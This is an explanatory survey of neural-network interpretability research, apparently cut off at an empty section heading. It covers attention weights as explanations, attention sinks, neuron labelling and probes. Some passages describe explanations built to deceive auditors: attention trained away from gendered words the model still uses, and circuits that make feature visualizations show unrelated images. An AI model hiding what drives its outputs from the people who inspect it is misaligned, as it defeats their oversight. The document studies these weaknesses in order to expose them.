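Bahdanau and colleagues drew the attention weights as a grid, with the English words along one side and the French words along the other. Most of the bright squares, which mark large weights, lay on the diagonal. For "European Economic Area", which becomes "zone économique européenne", the bright squares started at "Area" and went back one English word at a time. For "the man", which becomes "l'homme", the weights for "l'" fell on both "the" and "man", and a translator needs the noun to choose between "le", "la" and "l'". The researchers wrote that the pictures show which source positions "were considered more important" for each French word.

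This belief was reasonable, because three of the four pictures showed randomly chosen sentences and attention had raised the score on a standard measure of translation quality from 17.82 to 26.75. Attention maps for translation can also be checked against human judgments of which words correspond. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) printed such reference alignments next to its own maps. But Bahdanau and colleagues had explained that each h_j contains information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words around position j. A large weight at "Area" therefore applies to a summary of the sentence centred on "Area".

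Researchers overlooked that detail as they applied attention to other tasks. Li and colleagues wrote in 2016 that attention provides "an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Others used the weights to explain medical predictions, or to check whether a system that predicts people's occupations relies on gender. These tasks have no reference alignment, so the only evidence for a heatmap that highlights sensible words is that it looks plausible.

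### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the assumption behind the heatmaps. One of them had earlier presented attention as a source of interpretability. Their main model was a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions and carries information from word to word, with an attention layer on top. They trained it to judge film reviews, spot tweets about drug side effects, sort news articles and newsgroup posts, and detect diabetes and types of anaemia in hospital records. Other versions answered questions about a passage or decided whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they trained simpler networks in which no information passes between words before the attention layer.

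If attention weights show which words matter, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with the gradient and with the effect of deleting each word, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. Average agreement with the gradient ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks for the BiLSTM, compared with 0.48 to 0.84 for the simpler networks. The gradient and the deletion test usually agreed with each other much better than either did with the BiLSTM's attention, so noise in τ is unlikely to explain the gap.

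They also asked whether different weights would have led to a different prediction. This requires a measure of how much the prediction changes and another of how much the weights change. For predictions they used total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities:

TVD(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) = ½ Σ_i |ŷ₁ᵢ − ŷ₂ᵢ|

For weights they used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set of weights with the average m of the two:

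JSD(α₁, α₂) = ½ KL(α₁ ‖ m) + ½ KL(α₂ ‖ m), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

It is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that do not overlap at all.

For the phrase "a dull film", the attention weights can change a lot while the prediction hardly changes, because a BiLSTM may spread the tone of "dull" to the neighbouring words, leaving nearly the same number at all three positions.

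| Tone at "a", "dull", "film" | Probability with weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | Probability with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −2, 0 (no context) | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| −1.9, −2, −1.9 (with context) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.008 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights is 0.31 in both rows. In the lower row, the prediction is nearly the same whether the heatmap highlights "film" or "dull".

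Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. In many cases the prediction barely changed, even when one word had originally received a very large weight. For each text, they then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the total variation distance (TVD) between the predictions within 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the old and new weights often came close to its maximum of 0.69. In one negative review, the search moved most of the weight from "waste" to "was" without affecting the output. Diabetes was an exception. When the network predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis.

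They acknowledged two limitations that their title did not reflect. Gradients and deletion tests are not ground truth for how a network works either, and an attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the weights they had found.

### Removing the most attended parts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested attention against a weaker standard. They reasoned that even if attention weights do not identify the important words, they should at least rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance. Using networks that sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the network's decision changed.

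Removing the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. When it did not, the two weights tended to be nearly equal. This supports using attention weights as explanations, but most of the effects were tiny. In the main design, which applied attention to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per document, 84% to 90% of documents kept their label whichever of the two weights was removed. This is partly because documents are repetitive, and one sentence about football may be enough to classify a question as sports.

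To get around this redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed inputs one after another, starting with the highest attention weight, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared attention with a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every network with an encoder that mixes context, the gradient ranking flipped the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. The test favored the gradient, which estimates roughly what the test measures. But the comparison still shows that smaller sets of inputs were enough to flip the decision and that attention had missed them. In networks without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which again points to the mixing of context as the cause of attention's weaker rankings. Serrano and Smith called attention a noisy predictor of importance,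 a milder verdict than Jain and Wallace's.

### The reply: four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. The attention layer and the layers around it adapt to each other during training, but Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the layer that computes them and chose new ones separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 positions, and the classifier reduces them all to one number, so many different mixtures can be expected to give the same result. No single network had produced all these alternative weights, and perhaps none could. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests they considered fairer and ran them on the classification tasks.

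They began by fixing all the attention weights at the same value and retraining the network. If the network does just as well, attention contributes little to its performance, and there is little point in asking what the weights explain. On two news tasks, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped those tasks. The score fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on long film reviews and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task.

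Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the same network eight times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights varied by chance. The weights hardly varied on short film reviews but varied a great deal on records of patients without diabetes, which makes the extreme alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive.

In the third test, they gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context, and kept those weights fixed while the network trained. If the attention weights pick out informative words, they should improve the simpler network's performance.

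| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the trained BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a network trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simpler network performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights are not arbitrary, though they may not be faithful. The test shows that they pick out words associated with the correct label, but the BiLSTM may not depend on them, and making them equal lowered its score by only 0.023 on long reviews. The weights also come from a network that has processed the whole text, so they may encode part of its prediction.

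The last row of the table comes from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter did what they thought Jain and Wallace should have done. They trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions while keeping its attention different, by minimizing

TVD(ŷ_new, ŷ_old) − λ KL(α_new ‖ α_old)

where a larger λ puts more value on different attention. They found such networks. With an average JSD between 0.41 and 0.51 from the original weights, these scored about as well as the originals on all four tasks. So very different attention can come with the same behaviour even in a properly trained network, though Jain and Wallace's search had considerably exaggerated how far the weights could move. With a larger λ, the networks for film reviews still predicted well, yet their weights were poor guides for the simpler network.

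The charge of unfairness is sound when people use the 2019 search to argue that the network might just as well have attended elsewhere. It is weaker against the more modest conclusion that, if almost any mixture of the activations gives the same output for a particular review, the choice of mixture did not decide that output. This holds for the original network without any retraining.

### Weights trained to mislead

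A heatmap that is merely unreliable could still serve as a rough check, so long as no one tampers with it. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how easy tampering is. They chose words that a network was not supposed to use, such as "Ms." and "he", and added a penalty to its training objective:

R = −λ log(1 − the total weight on the forbidden words)

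The penalty is zero when the forbidden words receive no attention weight and grows without limit as their share approaches 100%. It does not stop the network from using those words.

Pruthi and colleagues trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians by their short biographies. They had removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data, so gender was a useful clue, and accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.8% without the gendered words. In an ordinary BiLSTM, those words received 50.3% of the attention weight. When the model was trained with a penalty for attending to them, they received 0.08%, and accuracy was still 96.4%.

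The network was still using the words it had been trained to give little attention. In a related task, predicting gender from biographies, the researchers set the remaining attention weight on the pronouns to zero, and the BiLSTM still got over 99% right because it had already copied the information to neighbouring positions. A simpler network that could not copy information dropped to about 50%. During training, it had instead enlarged the activations of the pronouns, so that even a tiny weight on them affected the output. These workarounds were less effective on film reviews padded with a random sentence from Wikipedia, where the small networks lost much of their accuracy when trained to put little attention on the review, although BERT did not.

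Three graduate students then looked at 50 biographies with each kind of heatmap. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary weights, and 0% when they saw the manipulated ones. They rated the manipulated heatmaps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, not far below the 3.00 they gave the ordinary ones. Three is a very small sample, but the students agreed almost perfectly. A regulator therefore cannot clear a system of bias by looking at attention weights supplied by its developer. The experiment does not show that ordinary training produces weights that mislead in this way.

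### What the dispute settled

Bastings and Filippova thought the debate was largely irrelevant, because the goal of most of these papers was to tell a developer which input words mattered for a prediction, and saliency methods exist to do that. Those methods follow the calculation from input to output, while attention describes one step in the middle, after information from different words has already mixed. Attention isn't much more convenient either, since a gradient takes about one extra line of code. Researchers were even judging attention by how well it agreed with gradients, when they could have used the gradients directly. In translation, where the attention pictures had started, other researchers had found that saliency methods gave better word alignments than attention. Bastings and Filippova did not endorse any particular saliency method, and several had done poorly in tests on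 images.

Bibal and colleagues replied in their survey that networks learn attention anyway, to perform better, so it would be useful if the weights could also explain something. Some of the work they reviewed tries to make the weights explanatory. Mohankumar and colleagues, for example, noticed that an LSTM's activations are very similar from one position to the next, as in the lower row of the "dull film" table. When they trained networks to make the activations more distinct, the attention weights became more faithful and more plausible. This is good evidence that mixed context caused much of the problem.

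Some findings hold under any definition of explanation. In recurrent text classifiers, attention weights do not reliably rank words by their effect on the prediction, and a developer can train the network to put little weight on a word it uses. The task also matters. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues found that changing the weights does little harm when the input is a single text but badly damages translation and comparisons of two sentences. Consistent with this, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training failed to produce different attention when applied to question answering and sentence comparison.

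The two papers disagreed less than their titles suggest, and the rest of the dispute depended on what people wanted from an explanation. Jain and Wallace held that attention weights explain a prediction only if very different weights would not produce the same one. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides an explanation, though not the only one. If an explanation only has to be plausible, it doesn't matter that other weights would fit, and the right test is to ask people. The results of such tests are mixed. Some studies found that attention matched the words people chose, but Mohankumar and colleagues found that much of it fell on punctuation. If an explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its prediction, Wiegreffe and Pinter largely agreed with Jain and Wallace, and thought their own results should make anyone looking for the one true account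 of how a network links its input to its output more cautious.

Later work weakened even the argument from correlations, which both sides had accepted. Neely and colleagues compared five other explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients, and found that they agreed only slightly with one another. They therefore rejected agreement as a test, since attention should not be singled out for failing to match methods that do not match each other.

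Recent papers still repeat the slogan without these qualifications. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) cites Wiegreffe and Pinter for the statement that attention weights are not explanations, which is nearly the reverse of their argument. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) says that removing low-attention words sometimes caused "catastrophic failures", although Serrano and Smith reported nothing that severe. The same review sensibly concludes that researchers should switch components off and see what happens.

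### What changes in transformers

Most of the evidence from 2019 concerns recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, differ from these in important ways. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. In each head, every position computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. Matching one position's query with another's key gives the weight between them, and the first position then receives the weighted sum of the values. BERT's standard version has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 heatmaps for one sentence.

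One mathematical difficulty is that many sets of attention weights can give exactly the same output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that this happens when a text has sufficiently more positions than a head's value vectors have numbers. For example, if three positions have the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give 2. In BERT, each value vector has 64 numbers, and texts often have many more positions than that.

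Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. In the small example, this leaves (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) in both cases. These numbers no longer add up to one, and in larger examples some may be negative, so they are harder to read as shares. BERT's middle layers put a great deal of weight on the marker that separates sentences, but this peak disappears in the corrected weights.

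The other difficulty is that heatmaps label each position with its input word, although positions exchange information in every layer. An arrow from "ashamed" to "film" in layer 10 connects two mixtures of information from several positions. Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, traced this mixing in a version of BERT trained on film reviews. For each layer, they found the vocabulary entry closest to the activation at a given position. In their example, the position of "ashamed" stayed closest to "ashamed" up to layer 9. In layer 10 the nearest entry was the sentence separator, and by the last layer the nearest entries included "2005" and "courses". They concluded that activations are a reasonable stand-in for the input words in early layers, but not from about layer 8 on.

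This result came from one model, and the nearest word is a crude test. When Brunner and colleagues trained a mapping from the activations back to the input words, they could still identify most words, though less well in late layers. They also found that a position's own word usually remained the largest single contributor, even though the context as a whole contributed a lot. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) gives a reason. A transformer adds the output of attention to what was already at the position, then rescales the sum. In BERT, these steps greatly reduce the contribution of attention. Positions therefore mix less than the heatmaps suggest, which makes the word labels more defensible. Attention also has less influence than the heatmaps suggest, which would explain why researchers could often replace a head's learned weights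 with equal ones with almost no loss in performance.

A network's activation at a given position is not guaranteed to correspond to the input at that position. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) proves this for networks that process an image as a row of patches. People often decode the activation at each patch to find where the network represents an object, such as an elephant. For the task studied in the proof, some optimal weights produce a map that marks the right patches, while others produce an inverted map. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) found that attention maps still looked linguistic after they had shuffled the words' activations, so a reader can't tell from looking at a map whether positions still correspond to their inputs.

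*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout to estimate how information mixes between positions across layers. Rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers and accounts for the part of each activation that passes through unchanged. If position A takes half its content from B in one layer, and B took half its content from C in the layer before, rollout attributes a quarter of A's content to C. Rollout scores agree better with gradients and deletion tests than raw attention does, but they still leave out the values and everything else that happens between attention layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" and "information flow" only for what rollout computes, not for the exact path of the activations, a restriction that was missing from the heatmaps of the 2010s.

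Large language models clearly show that a large attention weight can have a small effect. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first position receives the largest weight in 98% of heads, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), although it usually carries little or no information about the content. Researchers call such positions attention sinks. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a position's contribution depends on its weight times the size of its value, and that sinks often have very small values. A heatmap shows only the weights, so a position with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.01 looks more important than one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 2, even though the first adds 0.009 and the second adds 0.2.

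Some sinks can contribute to a head's output, however. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes two mechanisms that produce the same bright stripe on an attention map. A head may attend to a position with a value near zero, which adds almost nothing, or it may use a position with a substantial value to send the same information everywhere. The two mechanisms differ in the size of the values and in the output, so researchers have to examine more than the weights to distinguish them.

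Models that answer questions about pictures also have sinks among the image patches. Earlier researchers thought this attention was misplaced and redistributed it over the rest of the image. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that when such a sink was removed from several of these models, its attention went back to the sink in the text rather than to the relevant object, and the answers barely changed. The attention map did change, which matters for software that uses the map to crop an image or choose which patches to discard.

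*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses attention weights more modestly, as inputs to a second, trained model that estimates how much the original model's answer would change if a region of the image were blocked. The inputs are the average attention from a stretch of the answer to that region, taken separately for each head, so a model with 32 layers of 36 heads gives 1,152 numbers. Collecting the weights takes little extra computation because the original model has already computed them, and researchers can check the estimates by blocking the region.

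## Single neurons and their labels, 2012 to 2025

Saliency maps and attention heatmaps explain one prediction at a time. To describe what a network had learned overall, researchers looked at its individual units, or neurons. In image networks, "neuron" often means a whole channel, averaged over the image. The usual method was to run many inputs through the network, find the few that activated a neuron most strongly, and name the neuron after what those inputs had in common.

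### The cat neuron and the sentiment neuron

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They then tested every neuron as a detector, counting an image as a face, for example, if the neuron's activation passed a threshold. The best neuron for cats classified 74.8% of the test images correctly, and it became famous as the "cat neuron" after the paper appeared at a conference in 2012.

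Answering "not a cat" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best neuron in the same network with random weights scored 66.0%, so training had made a difference. Le and colleagues deserve credit for reporting the randomized baseline. But the trained neuron was still wrong about a quarter of the images. This is hard to guess from the pictures in the paper, because they show the test images that activated the neuron most and a cat's face the researchers computed to activate it even more.

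For *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI trained a language model to continue Amazon reviews character by character, without labelling any review as favourable or unfavourable. A classifier using only one of the model's 4,096 neurons then identified the sentiment of film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all of them. Radford and colleagues took the small gap to suggest that this neuron held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

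The other neurons may contain the same information as the sentiment neuron, because the gap shows only that they add little to it. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by retraining the classifier without the sentiment neuron.

| Neurons given to the classifier | Accuracy on short film reviews | Accuracy on long film reviews |
|---|---|---|
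| All | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 91.46% |

They also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons, and most did better on the short reviews than the sentiment neuron alone.

This deletion affected only the added classifier, so it doesn't show whether the language model uses the neuron when generating text. Radford and colleagues had tested that informally. When they held the neuron at 1, the model produced favourable reviews, and at −1 it produced mostly unfavourable ones. "Sentiment neuron" is therefore a fair name for what the neuron can do, though it misleads people who take it to mean that the model represents sentiment only there.

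### Deleting selective neurons

If a network recognizes cats by means of a cat neuron, then deleting that neuron should do more harm than deleting one that responds a little to everything. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in three image networks. They scored each neuron by

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

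where μ_max is its average activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 8 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.6, and one that activates only on cats scores 1. They then fixed each neuron at zero and measured how much worse the network became.

A neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage caused by deleting it was 0.095. In a network trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less, although this came mostly from the early layers. In a larger ImageNet network, deleting selective neurons did no more harm than deleting others.

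A later paper, *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018), confirmed the result for comparisons across layers, but found that within a single layer the more selective neurons tended to matter more. Both can be true because selective neurons are more common in later layers, where deletions do less harm anyway. Morcos and colleagues had seen no relationship within the later layers, but they had deleted neurons one at a time, while the follow-up deleted them in growing groups. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that deleting one neuron may do no harm because others duplicate it. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by penalizing selectivity during training, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks could do without selectivity.

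These results all concern selectivity for whole classes. Morcos and colleagues had warned that neurons selective for simpler features might be different. *Selectivity considered harmful* describes experiments by Ukita in which deleting neurons tuned to the orientation of edges reduced accuracy.

### What the top examples leave out

A label can also be wrong about what activates the neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 2 if a sentence contains a quotation and by 1 if the sentence is about music. Suppose also that a researcher runs 1,000 questions from a web forum through the network.

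| Kind of question | Number | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes a song title | 10 | 3 |
| Quotes something else | 90 | 2 |
| About music, without a quotation | 100 | 1 |
| Anything else | 800 | 0 |

The ten questions that activate the neuron most are all about song titles, so the researcher labels it "song titles". But 190 of the 200 questions that activate it quote no song title. The label also leads to wrong predictions, since a question that quotes a law activates the neuron more than one that asks about a song without using quotation marks. The same procedure would produce the label "music" on an encyclopedia without quotation marks and "quotations" on a collection of court rulings.

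### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in a real model. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and recorded the final layer's 768 activations at the marker that opens each sentence. For a given neuron, they read the ten sentences in one collection that activated it most.

The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly differed between collections of text. In questions from Quora, they were about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In Wikipedia passages, they described events, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940, and began with a date. In novels, they were about characters taking a document out of a briefcase or a business card out of a pocket. Each set suggests a clear label, and a researcher who had used only one collection would have had no reason to doubt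 it.

To find out how common this was, the researchers labelled sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Some sets were the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction (a randomly weighted sum of all 768 activations), and some were random sentences. Two people looked at each set, and both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

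The most damaging part of this result is that random directions looked just as meaningful as the neurons, though nobody would expect training to have placed a concept along a direction picked at random. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave three reasons for the result. First, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so sentences on one topic form a cluster, and the sentences furthest out in almost any direction are likely to be neighbours. Second, each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space, so a different cluster lies furthest out in a given direction. Third, some people find patterns very easily; one annotator reported 1.6 patterns per set, while another reported 0.56.

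A few odd sentences made the illusion worse. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 different neurons, and the most unusual 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left those questions out.

Some patterns did hold in all four collections. For about 1.6% of the pairings of a neuron with a common word, the word became steadily more frequent or steadily less frequent as the activation rose, which would almost never happen by chance. But these were mostly words like "can", "is" and "that", not the topics people had seen in the top ten.

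The study covered one model and mainly its last layer, so other neurons may behave more consistently. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next word should behave consistently across contexts. Most of the paper's sets of top examples came from several collections, which supports the argument, but the paper also examined only the neurons' highest activations.

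### Images made to excite a neuron

With image models, researchers can also study a neuron without a collection of examples, by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. Erhan and colleagues introduced this method, called feature visualization, in 2009. The raw results look noisy, so later versions add rules that favour natural-looking pictures. In theory, the final image shows what the neuron responds to, regardless of which images a dataset happens to contain.

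In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether synthetic images help people predict what excites a neuron. Participants chose which of two photographs strongly excited a certain neuron, using either synthetic images for that neuron or other photographs that excited it as a guide. They were right 82% of the time with the synthetic images and 92% with the photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and neurons that earlier authors had picked as especially interpretable were only slightly easier to predict.

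The synthetic images clearly contain real information, but the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, contain more and take almost no effort to find. The main experiment had only ten participants, though a second with 23 gave the same ranking. The task was also easy because one photograph always came from the top of the neuron's range and the other from the bottom. High scores therefore don't show that people could predict the neuron's responses in the middle of the range, where the label "song titles" was wrong.

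Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make the images show anything at all. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. They trained an extra unit E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images made by feature visualization, which are easy to tell apart. With a very large constant k, the circuit amounts to

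B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

On a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but its visualization shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to the whole last layer of an ImageNet network, even making its units' visualizations show the Mona Lisa, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A regulator therefore cannot rely on feature visualizations supplied by the developer, and the same is true of attention weights.

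Most networks contain no such trick, so they also examined an unaltered one. If the synthetic image for "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should excite roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations it produced resembled those from cat photographs about as little as activations from photographs of unrelated things did. The resemblance increased only in the last third.

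They also proved that knowing where a neuron's activation is highest and lowest reveals very little about its activation elsewhere. For example, two neurons with a single input x might both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, but one may already have reached 0.9 at x = 0.1, while the other stays below 0.1 until x = 0.9. Feature visualization gives the same result for both, although at x = 0.5 one is almost fully active and the other almost inactive. This is a worst case, and people in Borowski's experiment did much better than it suggests. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to form hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by other means.

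### Labels written by language models

People can label a few dozen neurons by hand, but a language model has hundreds of thousands. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labeling in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 was given pieces of text and a neuron's activations on them, and wrote a label. A model then used only the label to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI published labels and scores for every neuron in GPT-2.

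OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Scores improved when OpenAI had GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples and revise its label based on the neuron's responses to them.

The few labels with high scores could still have been right. Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked them in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They read a label as the claim that the neuron activates on all texts that mention a concept and on no others. They also intervened on the neurons to test the stronger claim that the model uses them to process the concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the interventions had little or no effect.

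Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, traced the gap between good scores and bad labels to the scoring method. The table below illustrates the problem with the invented music neuron. The middle column gives the share of the top ten questions that fit each label. The last column gives the overlap, which is the number of questions that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

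| Label | Fits the top ten | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Song titles | 100% | 0.05 |
| Questions | 100% | 0.20 |
| Quotations | 100% | 0.50 |
| Music | 100% | 0.55 |
| Quotations or music | 100% | 1.00 |

Anyone who looks only at the top ten will find all five labels perfect, including "questions", which applies to everything in the collection.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for scoring methods. The first randomly removes half of the inputs a correct label applies to, making the label too narrow. The second adds random inputs until the correct label applies to twice as many, making it too broad. A sound method should lower the score in both tests. Only five of 18 methods reliably did so, including the overlap in the table and ordinary correlation. Checking only the top examples, perhaps the most common method, never detected the labels that were too broad.

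OpenAI's score was a correlation, but it was calculated on a sample in which half the examples came from the neuron's highest activations and half were random. With that sampling, the score fell for just 60% of the labels that were too broad, compared with 99.9% when all examples were random. The texts that would show that a label is too broad are those that mention the concept without activating the neuron, and if the concept is rare, a couple of dozen random texts will seldom include one. Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, and a label with a perfect score may still describe a neuron that the network hardly uses.

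### Claims about neurons that hold up

Some neurons have a clear meaning. Each neuron in the last layer of an image classifier stands for one class, because training forces it to. Oikarinen and colleagues used these neurons to compare scoring methods against known answers. For other neurons, a label can be a good description if it predicts the neuron's activations across their whole range and on several kinds of text or image. The sentiment neuron also passed a rough test of use, and when Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the model, a similar neuron appeared, but with its sign reversed.

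A single neuron is often the wrong thing to label. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that as a language model trains, its general mechanisms for a task stay fairly stable while the specific neurons involved keep changing. They also cite evidence that class-selective neurons are left over from an early stage of training. A combination of neurons may be a better candidate, such as the sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues erased. They found such directions in a range of models. But directions need the same tests as neurons, because random directions fooled Bolukbasi's annotators just as easily. Starting in 2023, researchers also applied OpenAI's labelling method, including its sampling, to the latents of sparse autoencoders.

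## Probes, 2016 to 2026: information that is present but may not be used

To probe a network, researchers choose a property, such as the tense of a verb, and test whether they can predict it from all of a layer's activations together, whereas to label a neuron they start with the neuron and look for a property that fits it. Probing became popular after 2016 because it takes little compute, works on any network and gives an accuracy score as a percentage. Researchers often cited high scores as evidence that networks had learned grammar, and sometimes that they used it.

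### From "readable" to "knows"

To train a probe, researchers run labelled sentences through a network whose weights they keep fixed, record the activations h, and train a small classifier on them. The simplest kind is linear:

probabilities = softmax(A h + b)

Training changes only A and b. Softmax turns the scores into shares that sum to one, as it does for attention weights. Some researchers add a hidden layer in case a weighted sum cannot pick out the property.

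In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) published ten probing tests for sentence encoders, each with 100,000 training sentences. One test is to identify the tense of the main verb, and another is to identify whether the subject is singular or plural. They carefully described success on the tense test as a sign that the encoder stores "readable tense information". Elsewhere, they also wrote of "linguistic knowledge" and described some encoders as more "linguistically aware" than others.

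In the same paper, Conneau and colleagues also tested encoders with random weights, and the very high score of one of them was a warning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for one encoder design, a BiLSTM, and for a plain average of word embeddings (lists of numbers that each represent a word).

| Source of the activations | Tense | Subject number | Sentence structure | Replaced word |
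|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the commonest answer | 50.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| Average of word embeddings | 89.1 | 82.1 | 68.1 | 54.2 |
| BiLSTM with random weights | 89.2 | 85.8 | 71.8 | 73.3 |
| BiLSTM trained to translate into French | 89.5 | 90.3 | 81.9 | 73.2 |
| BiLSTM trained on inference | 86.7 | 80.7 | 70.5 | 62.1 |

Training an encoder to translate raised the probe's score on tense by 0.3 points over a random encoder. The word embeddings had already been trained on other text, and in 95.2% of the tense test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. A probe can therefore do well from a rough average of the words. On sentence structure, meaning the sequence of main parts such as subject and verb phrase, the probe scored ten points higher with the translation encoder than with the random one, so training had contributed something there.

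The "replaced word" column is harder to explain. The probe has to spot sentences with one noun or verb swapped for another. Averaging the embeddings barely helps, yet the random BiLSTM matches the trained one. Conneau and colleagues credited the design of the network but could not say how it helped. The encoder trained on inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) scored below the random encoder in all four columns. Inference training still gave the best results on practical tasks, so a high probe score is evidently not what makes an encoder useful.

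### Control tasks

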